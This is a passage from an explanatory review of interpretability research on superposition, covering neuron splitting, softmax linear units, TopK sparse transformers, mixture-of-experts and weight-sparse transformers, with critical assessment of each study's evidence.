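By the same calculation, random splitting can leave a clause with no neuron connected to all of its variables. Under the formula of Kong and colleagues, a 95% chance that all eight clauses have such a neuron requires about 41 original neurons. With eight original neurons, roughly 40% of the clauses have none. The split network has to compute each of these clauses using several neurons, which may explain why it performs much worse than the informed split. Kong and colleagues did find that the clause patterns were more broken up across neurons after random splitting.

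They also measured sharing more directly. Feature capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, and equals 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others:

$$C_i=\frac{\langle w_i,w_i\rangle^2}{\sum_j\langle w_i,w_j\rangle^2}.$$

For the 32-variable task, total capacity rose from 3.9 in the dense network to 7.0 with informed splitting and 6.8 with random splitting. The average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17, respectively.

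Part of this improvement is automatic. Two sub-neurons from the same original neuron have no inputs in common, so their similarity is zero. Randomly splitting each neuron in two halves the expected similarity between sub-neurons from different originals before any further training, because fewer of their connections coincide. The measures are also nearly the same for informed and random splits, although informed splits are consistently more accurate on this task. A further test gives better evidence of separation. Kong and colleagues grouped the variables by their weights and recovered the true clauses much more reliably from the informed split than from the dense network.

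### Images, where nobody knows the features

Kong and colleagues then applied the method to image classification. In one set of experiments, a fixed model called CLIP turned each image into a vector, and a small network assigned it to one of the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset. For the informed split, they grouped inputs with similar weights in the dense network. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

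| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Informed split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.3 |

Random splits did as well as informed ones, so the grouping probably did not find the real features, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. The gains were large only in very narrow networks. At a given width, they were larger when the network had to distinguish more categories.

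The pattern was similar when a convolutional network, a common type of image model, learned to produce the vectors at the same time. With vectors of 256 numbers and eight neurons, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 48.4% with informed splitting and 47.9% with random splitting. With vectors of 512 numbers, informed splitting reached 42.3% but random splitting only 14.9%. The dense network scored 1.0% there, which is no better than guessing among 100 categories. Because it had failed to learn anything, the gain over it is weak evidence about interference between features.

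Some of the other gains also have a simpler explanation. A network with four neurons has to derive all 100 category scores from four numbers, and splitting gives it more numbers to work with, even if no neuron becomes more specialised. But Kong and colleagues showed that width alone isn't enough, by testing networks with the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights but with overlapping inputs. These usually did worse than the proper splits, and with many sub-neurons they did worse than the dense network. However, choosing the connections independently also means that some inputs, and the weights trained for them, are lost altogether, so the comparison doesn't show that the advantage comes from reduced interference.

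These results appear to conflict with those of Jermyn and colleagues, who found that wide, sparse layers did worse than dense ones. However, Kong and colleagues removed connections only after the dense network had learned useful weights, and they kept almost all of those weights. Their networks also started out extremely narrow, while Jermyn and colleagues were trying to reduce the computation needed for layers that already had more neurons than features. Neither result establishes what happens when a wide language model has sparse weights from the start.

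*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons to improve interpretability rather than accuracy. It identifies the concepts that a trained neuron responds to and gives each its own sub-neuron. Each incoming connection goes to the sub-neurons of the concepts for which it clearly matters most. If no concepts clearly stand out, its weight is divided equally among all the sub-neurons. The aim is to separate the concepts without changing the network's behaviour, which requires identifying them correctly.

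### Related features

More neurons remove the need to share and make accidental collisions rarer, but they don't guarantee that training will separate the features. For some features, complete separation may not be desirable. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unrelated features that share dimensions to save space from related features whose arrangement carries information. For example, a model might keep the days of the week in a common plane because their positions represent the order of the week. Giving each day its own neuron would remove the overlap, but the network would then have to represent the order in some other way.

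## An early attempt: softmax linear units and one-hot neurons

In 2022, shortly before publishing the toy models, Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage features from sharing neurons, without adding neurons, by changing a language model's activation function. The new function was meant to preserve activity concentrated in a few neurons and shrink activity spread across many. *Softmax Linear Units* describes the first well-documented case in which a sparsity constraint on a language model seems to have hidden superposition rather than removed it.

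### How the softmax rewards concentrated activity

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. It multiplies each neuron's input $x_i$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron. Elhage and colleagues replaced this factor with a softmax, which makes the factors of all the neurons in the layer add up to one:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

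Suppose a layer has four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0). The first neuron's factor is about 0.95, so the output is (3.79, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged. The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) form a vector of the same length, but each neuron has a factor of 1/4, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the vector's length drops from 4 to 1. Large inputs also suppress small ones. With inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the output is about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), so the ratio between large and small values grows from 4 to about 80.

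If a feature drives $n$ neurons equally and the others contribute little to the softmax denominator, SoLU divides the feature's activations by $n$. Spreading a feature over hundreds of neurons therefore makes its activations hundreds of times smaller, but using a block of three or four, as in the storage codes described earlier, only reduces them to a third or a quarter. SoLU also doesn't set any nonzero input to exactly zero.

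### What the normalisation repaired

With SoLU alone, models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added layer normalisation after SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this change, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but differed little from ordinary models on most tests.

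Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides the results by their standard deviation. (It also applies learned gains and offsets, which don't matter here.) Making every entry a thousand times smaller makes the standard deviation a thousand times smaller too, so the result stays the same. Three examples show what this does to activity that SoLU has suppressed:

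| Inputs | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

In the second row, a feature is spread over the last two neurons. After SoLU, its activations are about a tenth of the 3.79 in the first row, so someone looking for strongly active neurons would ignore them. After normalisation, the vectors in both rows have the same length, so later layers can use either equally well. Normalisation would erase a uniform vector such as (2, 2, 2, 2), because subtracting the average leaves only zeros, but it preserves uneven patterns.

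Elhage and colleagues point out that the softmax's denominator has no effect on the rest of the network. It divides every entry by the same number, and the normalisation cancels this:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\cdot e^{x}).$$

The division that penalised spread-out activity therefore changes only the activations before the normalisation, and these are the ones they tried to interpret.

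The exponential in the numerator still matters. In the third row, the first neuron is strongly active while the spread-out feature is present. That feature now creates a difference of only 0.03 between the last two neurons and the second one, compared with 2 when it was alone. This fits their hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features: those with their own neurons, which dominate whenever they are present, and the rest, which have a large effect only on inputs where no such feature is active.

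### What the human ratings could detect

To find out whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues compared 60 neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, from one to 64 layers. Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, typically looking at 20 snippets of text in which it fired strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

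In the models with one to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60% of SoLU neurons. At 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise, but they don't know why the benefit shrank. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU. It scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the improvement may come from the normalisation.

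SoLU was useful in practice. The researchers had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons that responded to particular words in particular languages, such as "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Other neurons responded to base64-encoded text, or only to numbers that counted people.

But the ratings covered only strong activations, and under the two-tier hypothesis the hidden features are among the weak ones. A layer could score well while using many features that no rater would see. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a note after publication saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that neurons with one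 meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least in networks designed so that each neuron's strong activations have one meaning.

### Evidence for the hidden features

For neurons that seemed interpretable, Elhage and colleagues also compared texts at many activation levels, before and after the normalisation. Many more texts were unrelated to the neuron's apparent meaning after the normalisation, especially at low activations. One researcher then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts, and found the same pattern. He knew which examples came from before the normalisation and which from after, so the result may be biased, though the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

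"Softmax Linear Units" concluded that many features not aligned with neurons probably remained, that the model's performance depended on them, and that they were arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. It did not estimate how many there were. The paper still described SoLU as an improvement, because SoLU made more of the features understandable. It also called the recovery in performance the "first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for preferring superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

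The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Normalisation might have improved performance by making training easier, which is why the team originally added it. The unrelated texts that weakly activate the same neuron show that it responds to more than one thing, but that can happen without superposition, and the team did not identify the feature directions.

Neel Nanda, who had worked on the SoLU paper, still described the idea as speculation in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition* (2023). He suggested looking for cases where a neuron has a low activation before the normalisation but a large effect on the model's output. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues tried this at a hackathon with a one-layer SoLU model (*Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, 2023). They ablated activations after the normalisation and found no group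 that had been small before it but had a large effect on the loss.

This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, each contributes little, and a search for individually important neurons would probably miss it. Bagiński and colleagues also looked for places in the text where the MLP layer mattered but no neuron stood out, and found that the normalisation didn't enlarge activations more there. However, they compared average values before and after, and layer normalisation sets the average of every vector to zero before it applies its gains and offsets, so this comparison may be a poor test of rescaling. They left the question open and warned that they had not checked their results carefully.

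Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of a model's hidden layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, they used a trained linear map to connect the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another. Feeding SoLU representations into a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse at every layer they tried. Part of the difference may have another cause, since two identical SoLU models were also easier to connect than two identical GeLU models. The experiment also compared residual streams, so it can't show which features the MLP neurons share.

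Setting weak activations to exactly zero would block the route through the normalisation. The most extreme version of this leaves one neuron active.

### One active neuron can still have two meanings

After the SoLU work, researchers at Anthropic tried several other ways of making activations sparse during training. Bricken and colleagues report that they went as far as one-hot activations, where only one neuron in the layer is active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They had expected a network without superposition to perform badly but be easy to interpret, and they abandoned the approach because of this result.

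They explain it with a property of cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

Their example has four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, so it can make only two different predictions. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to divide its probability equally among the other three tokens whenever the neuron is off. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model gives their two tokens a probability of 1/2 each when it is on, and does the same for C and D when it is off. The losses in nats are:

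| Neuron fires for | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The shared neuron has the lower average loss because it does better on C and D, where an inactive neuron now rules out two contexts instead of one. On A and B alone it does worse, averaging 0.69 nats compared with 0.55 for the dedicated neuron. Sharing would also have the lower loss on those two contexts if the dedicated arrangement gave B's token a probability below 1/4, but here it gives 1/3.

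In this example, an on-off neuron carries the most information if it is on half the time. This favours grouping several rare contexts on one neuron, though a common context can justify its own. If A occurs twice as often as each of the others, the two arrangements carry the same amount of information.

The effect is much larger in a bigger one-hot layer. Suppose 100 neurons have to handle 1,000 equally common contexts, each with its own next token. If each neuron covers ten contexts, the loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. If 99 neurons cover one context each and the last neuron covers the remaining 901, the loss is 6.1 nats, not much better than the 6.9 nats from guessing among all 1,000 tokens.

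The shared neuron is polysemantic, but it does not encode A and B in superposition. Its activation does not distinguish context A from context B, so even the best decoder can explain only a third of the variance in whether A is present. This case therefore fails the recovery condition in the definition that Shi and colleagues use. In the SoLU models, the features were supposedly still usable after rescaling, but here the layer's activations do not contain the difference between A and B, so a sparse autoencoder trained on them could not recover it either.

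The outcome also depends on the loss function. If the model minimises the squared error of its four token probabilities instead, both arrangements have the same average loss, 0.5. When A is twice as common as each of the other tokens, squared error favours the dedicated neuron. Bricken and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They trained their sparse autoencoders on squared error, so this reason for polysemantic neurons doesn't apply to the learned dictionary.

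They concluded that architectural changes cannot produce fully monosemantic language models, which is more than the example shows. The example depends on having fewer neurons than contexts to distinguish. With four contexts and four one-hot neurons, giving each context its own neuron reduces the loss to zero, and any sharing increases it. The example also leaves out the other layers of a transformer, which might distinguish A from B without this neuron. Researchers have since returned to architectural sparsity with exact zeros, Korznikov and colleagues in the neurons and Gao and colleagues in the weights. Both groups use far more neurons than an ordinary model of similar ability, which reduces the pressure to merge contexts but may not remove it, because language contains so many different contexts.

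## TopK transformers: eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov and colleagues trained small language models whose MLP layers keep only the $K$ largest activations and set the rest to zero. The neurons in their main model are much easier to describe than ordinary neurons. It is harder to tell whether features still share neurons, because each label test covers only one neuron.

### What the sparsity costs

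Each MLP layer of this Sparse Transformer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

Row $i$ of $V_{\text{in}}$ is the pattern that makes neuron $i$ fire, and column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues call these the neuron's key and value.

The models have five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has $256M$ neurons, with $M$ ranging from 1 to 64 in powers of two, and $K$ is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. This gives 35 models, each trained once on about 4.9 billion tokens. Their losses roughly follow a power law:

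$$L \approx 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}.$$

Doubling the width lowers the loss by 2.6%, and doubling $K$ lowers it by 1%. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide would offset that increase.

That figure only compares sparse models with each other. The main model, with $M=32$ and $K=8$, has 8,192 neurons per layer, while the dense model with about the same loss has only 1,024. The formula is also rough at this scale. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the measured loss is 1.466. This error is about half the effect of cutting $K$ from 64 to 8.

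Korznikov and colleagues consider the extra width practical, since mixture-of-experts models already add many neurons without a proportional increase in computation. But a TopK layer has to compute the inputs to all 8,192 neurons before it can select the eight largest, so it could skip computation only in the second set of weights.

Very wide, very sparse layers also waste neurons, because a neuron that never makes the top $K$ gets no training signal. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to neurons that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. Even so, 22.9% of the neurons in the model with $M=64$ and $K=8$ ended up dead, meaning they fired on fewer than one token in a million. The figure was 3.5% at $M=32$, so they chose that model for their experiments.

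### How well labels predict the neurons

Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability with an automatic test called AutoInterp, on 100 randomly chosen neurons per model. The language model GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the texts that activated it most. It then used only this description to decide which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Ten of them did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

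| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| sparse, $K=8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The last two models differ only in the TopK rule, so extra width alone does not explain the improvement.

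Neurons may still have second meanings despite a score of 0.866. If GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected every inactive text, it recognised only 73% of the active ones. Poor descriptions probably explain some of the misses, but other missed texts may activate the neuron for a different reason. Korznikov and colleagues also chose the active texts in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so the test includes few weak activations.

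They then examined 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a specific concept for every one. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story and a third to loud noises. They also collected texts that activated these neurons weakly, which fit some labels better than others. The neuron for morals fires most strongly on "learned a lesson", and at a tenth of its maximum on phrases like "learned that it's important to share", which is clearly the same idea.

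Another neuron responds to the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". It also fires, at a tenth of its maximum, on "that" in "one day she heard that" and on "it" in "Lily didn't like it". These weaker activations could be faint versions of the same concept, or the neuron could have a second use.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give another reason not to rely on labels. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small open language model and forced each learned direction to stay close to a random starting direction. The labels for the resulting units scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for units trained normally. An autoencoder unit can have a clear label without matching anything the model uses. The Sparse Transformer does compute with its neurons, so they don't have that problem, but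 a good label is still weak evidence that a neuron represents exactly one feature.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found eleven MLP neurons that preserve 95% of this probability when all other MLP neurons are set to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to hunger or to a named character, and those in later layers promote verbs, including "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

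The circuit is small even compared with the number of active neurons. With eight active neurons per layer and token, a ten-token prompt produces up to 400 activations. Setting neurons to zero is also a milder intervention in a TopK transformer than in a dense model, because the average neuron is already zero on 99.9% of tokens.

The 11 neurons are sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Ablating them in the full model leaves a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons also support the same word. (Ablating 11 random neurons leaves 99.8%.) In 15 of the 16 prompts tested, at most 50 neurons preserved 95% of the probability, with a median of 12. Other neurons sometimes supported the prediction much more strongly than in the main example. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but ablating them left 90% of the probability.

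Neurons dedicated to a single circuit would explain such small circuits, but the same neurons could also belong to many other circuits in other stories. Searching on one prompt doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Known neurons as a test of other methods

When researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary language model, they have no list of true features to compare its results with. Korznikov and colleagues offer the Sparse Transformer as an "operational ground truth" for two reasons. First, the layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the kind of sum an autoencoder is supposed to find. Second, there is evidence that the neurons have clear meanings. The first reason is strong and doesn't depend on what the neurons mean. It also holds in a model trained on natural language, while most earlier tests with known answers used artificial data or toy tasks.

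They used the middle layer to compare a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder. Both had 8,192 units and kept eight active, like the layer itself. The autoencoder had to reconstruct the layer's output, and the transcoder had to predict it from the layer's input. They then matched each neuron's value vector to the most similar learned vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, while the best match among random vectors would have a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder still did better than the autoencoder when they changed the number of active units or the method of enforcing sparsity.

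The autoencoder could have reconstructed the output perfectly by learning the true vectors, but it learned others that worked nearly as well. The transcoder had more information because it also received the input, which determines which neurons fire. So the directions an autoencoder finds in a sparse layer may differ from the ones the layer uses.

Rare neurons may partly explain the low average. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran synthetic tests in which some features were much more common than others. A TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the known features, almost all of them common ones.

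The comparison also assumes that single neurons are the right units. Suppose two neurons represent one feature by always firing together with equal strength, and their value vectors are orthogonal and equally long. An autoencoder could represent the feature with one unit that points along the sum of those vectors. That unit's similarity to each neuron would be only 0.71, so the test would count a correct answer as a partial failure.

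### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer's 8,192 sparse ones. It reproduced the outputs with a normalised squared error of 0.078. To see which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, they averaged the dense neurons' activations over all the tokens on which the sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of each sparse neuron's total, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total.

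One dense neuron, for example, combined four unrelated sparse ones. They promote names of body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

The asymmetry between 20 and 150 mostly follows from the sizes of the layers, although Korznikov and colleagues consider it a sign of superposition. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons is linked to 20 dense ones, each of the 1,024 dense neurons must have 160 links on average. The more informative result is that 20 dense neurons are enough, because it means each sparse neuron affects only a small part of the dense layer.

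They also found that sparse neurons that often fire together correspond to similar groups of dense neurons. Their measure would produce some of this similarity anyway, since two neurons that fire on the same tokens have nearly the same averages. The weights are better evidence, because a dense neuron's weight vectors resemble a weighted average of those of its corresponding sparse neurons, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

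The experiment illustrates how neurons become polysemantic when a narrow layer has to reproduce the output of a wide one. But it doesn't show that the dense layer computes all 8,192 sparse activations in superposition. The dense layer only had to reproduce their sum, which has 256 dimensions, and could omit the contributions of rare neurons with little added error. Demonstrating superposition would also require recovering the individual sparse activations from the dense ones, which Korznikov and colleagues didn't try.

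### Where features can still overlap

The 8,192 value vectors of each layer must overlap in the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, however specialised the neurons are. The Welch bound implies that the largest overlap between any two is at least about 0.06, and for random directions it would be around a third. The TopK rule can't change this, so the stream stays superposed by construction.

The overlaps are tolerable because each layer adds at most eight vectors at a time. If the value vectors were random and eight neurons fired equally strongly, projecting the output onto each neuron's vector would typically give at least 0.77 for the eight active neurons and at most about 0.67 for the inactive ones. A threshold could barely separate the two groups, and it couldn't reliably distinguish an active neuron that fired at half strength from the inactive ones.

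Features can also share the neurons themselves. The extreme codes described earlier, with thousands of unrelated features per neuron, would have led to low label scores, but a milder code could still score well. For example, three neurons could stand for "dog", "cat" and "horse", and three more for "big", "small" and "old". Each neuron has a clear label, but together the six distinguish nine kinds of animal, such as a big dog or an old cat. If a later layer uses "big dog" and the other combinations as separate features, nine features share six neurons.

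This code works only for one animal at a time. A big dog and an old cat together activate the same four neurons as an old dog and a big cat. Labeling neurons one at a time would give six good labels but miss the nine combinations. The eight neurons active on any token form 28 pairs, and the labels don't show whether later layers use any of those pairs.

Eight active neurons per layer may also be too few. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on data generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average. An autoencoder with 11 active units learned the features correctly, but one with five mixed features that tend to occur together. The mixing reduced its squared error to 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder built from the true features and also limited to five active units. The paper also proves that with too few active units,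 the correct solution isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

The Sparse Transformer is trained to predict text rather than reconstruct activations, and it can spread features over five layers, so the result applies to it only by analogy. But if a layer needs more than eight features at once, training may also favor using one neuron for two features that often occur together, such as hunger and kitchens. That neuron might still get a sensible label because the features are related. Korznikov and colleagues trained models with $K$ up to 64 but report label scores only for $K=8$ and the dense models, so their results don't show how $K$ affects merging.

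### Switching whole blocks on and off

Mixture-of-experts models apply sparsity to blocks of neurons. Each MLP layer consists of smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts per layer and uses four for each token.

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because skipping most experts brings a network closer to computing only its active neurons.

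Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction on toy models that compress and reconstruct 100 equally important features. Their dense model had 20 hidden dimensions, and their mixture-of-experts models divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. The mixture-of-experts models mostly stayed near one feature per dimension, the most a layer can store without overlap.

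The mixtures had less superposition, as predicted, but they also had higher reconstruction error than the dense model at every level of feature sparsity. The difference in error shrank as the number of experts grew.

The trend with the number of experts is less certain than the comparison with the dense model. The three mixtures used one, two and five experts at a time, and the formula for features per dimension divides by this number. Dividing is correct if the formula weights each expert by how often the router uses it, because these frequencies add up to the number of active experts. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe the weights as the router's normalised output weights, which add up to one. Dividing would then be enough to make the mixtures with more active experts look less superposed.

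Features still overlapped considerably in further experiments. When all features were equally important, four experts with five dimensions each put all 20 features into superposition. In a larger test with ten dimensions per expert and a router that started from ordinary random weights, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no features without substantial overlap. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" if its direction doesn't overlap with the others, but they didn't measure whether individual neurons had single meanings.

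### Experts in real language models

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for single-meaning neurons in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of code, the researchers trained linear probes that could use only a few neurons. The best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model usually predicted the concept better than the best one in a dense model with a similar number of active parameters. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts. A mixture-of-experts model with about seven billion parameters also did better than a dense model of the same total size, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the difference.

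The comparison favours the mixtures in some ways, though. Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer for each concept in a dense model, but the best combination of layer and expert in a mixture. One of the mixtures, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best score is picked from 1,024 candidates and is more likely to be high by luck.

They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They balanced the examples of each concept before routing, but routing can upset that balance. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of positive examples found.) The results still suggest that experts contain cleaner neurons, but part of the advantage may come from the router. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition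 probably remains inside experts and could also occur between them.

Whole experts often have several unrelated roles. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B, then grouped those features by meaning. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 and 10.8 groups in the two models, compared with one group if the expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features were random. One expert handled both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

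Herbst and colleagues found that short descriptions fit most experts well, with F1 scores above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues point out that half of the examples in that test were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. They used the same method to write descriptions and obtained average scores of 0.38 and 0.31 on a test with 15% positive examples and stricter criteria for a match.

Lasy and colleagues explain the mixed roles in the same way as superposition in neurons. Programming directives and spices rarely appear together, so one expert can process both with little interference. Training also rewards the router for using all experts about equally. If a batch contains only a few subjects, this pressure splits each subject across several experts. This account is compatible with the results of Chaudhari and colleagues, which concern how an expert stores the features it receives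 rather than which features the router sends to it.

The combination of experts chosen for a token can also carry information. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that these combinations may be easier to interpret than single experts.

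## Weight-sparse transformers and the dispute over their circuits

TopK rules and expert routers limit which neurons are active on each token, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly limit the connections between neurons. They extracted very small circuits from the resulting models and could explain some of them almost completely. This suggests that sparse weights separate a network's tasks. However, the extraction method can produce small, plausible circuits that the model doesn't use, so a circuit's size is weak evidence about how much sharing remains between tasks.

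### Training with one weight in a thousand

The models are small transformers trained on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The next step still updates all the weights, so a zeroed weight can return if its new absolute value is among the largest in its matrix. Training starts with a dense network, and the share of nonzero weights then falls, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A similar rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back.

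A dense table predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. Gao and colleagues also keep at least four nonzero weights on every neuron so that fewer neurons die. They suspect that this keeps some useless neurons alive and makes randomly chosen neurons look less monosemantic.

Sparse weights make the choice of coordinates for the residual stream matter. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change what a transformer computes, but in a weight-sparse model it would turn most of the zeros in the weight matrices into nonzero values. A single coordinate of the stream, called a channel, can therefore have a meaning of its own.

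### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit's nodes are neurons, channels inside attention heads, and residual channels at the points where a layer reads or writes them. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

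The search gives every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. It keeps nodes with positive numbers in the circuit and replaces the activation of every other node with its average over the training data. The same choice applies to all prompts and all tokens. An optimiser adjusts these numbers, but not the model's weights, to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. A hard choice between keeping and deleting a node has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

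Gao and colleagues usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. After pruning, they also fitted a scale and a shift to the model's outputs, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

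Part of the sixteenfold difference may arise simply because the sparse model has fewer nonzero weights. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but might have 15 in a sparse one. A circuit can therefore have far fewer edges without having fewer nodes, so the edge count alone doesn't show how many neurons a behaviour needs.

Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits. Allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed width also lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. Longer training generally had the same two effects. The benefit of width fits the earlier parameter-counting argument that sharing neurons gains little when they are plentiful. But Gao and colleagues found it difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

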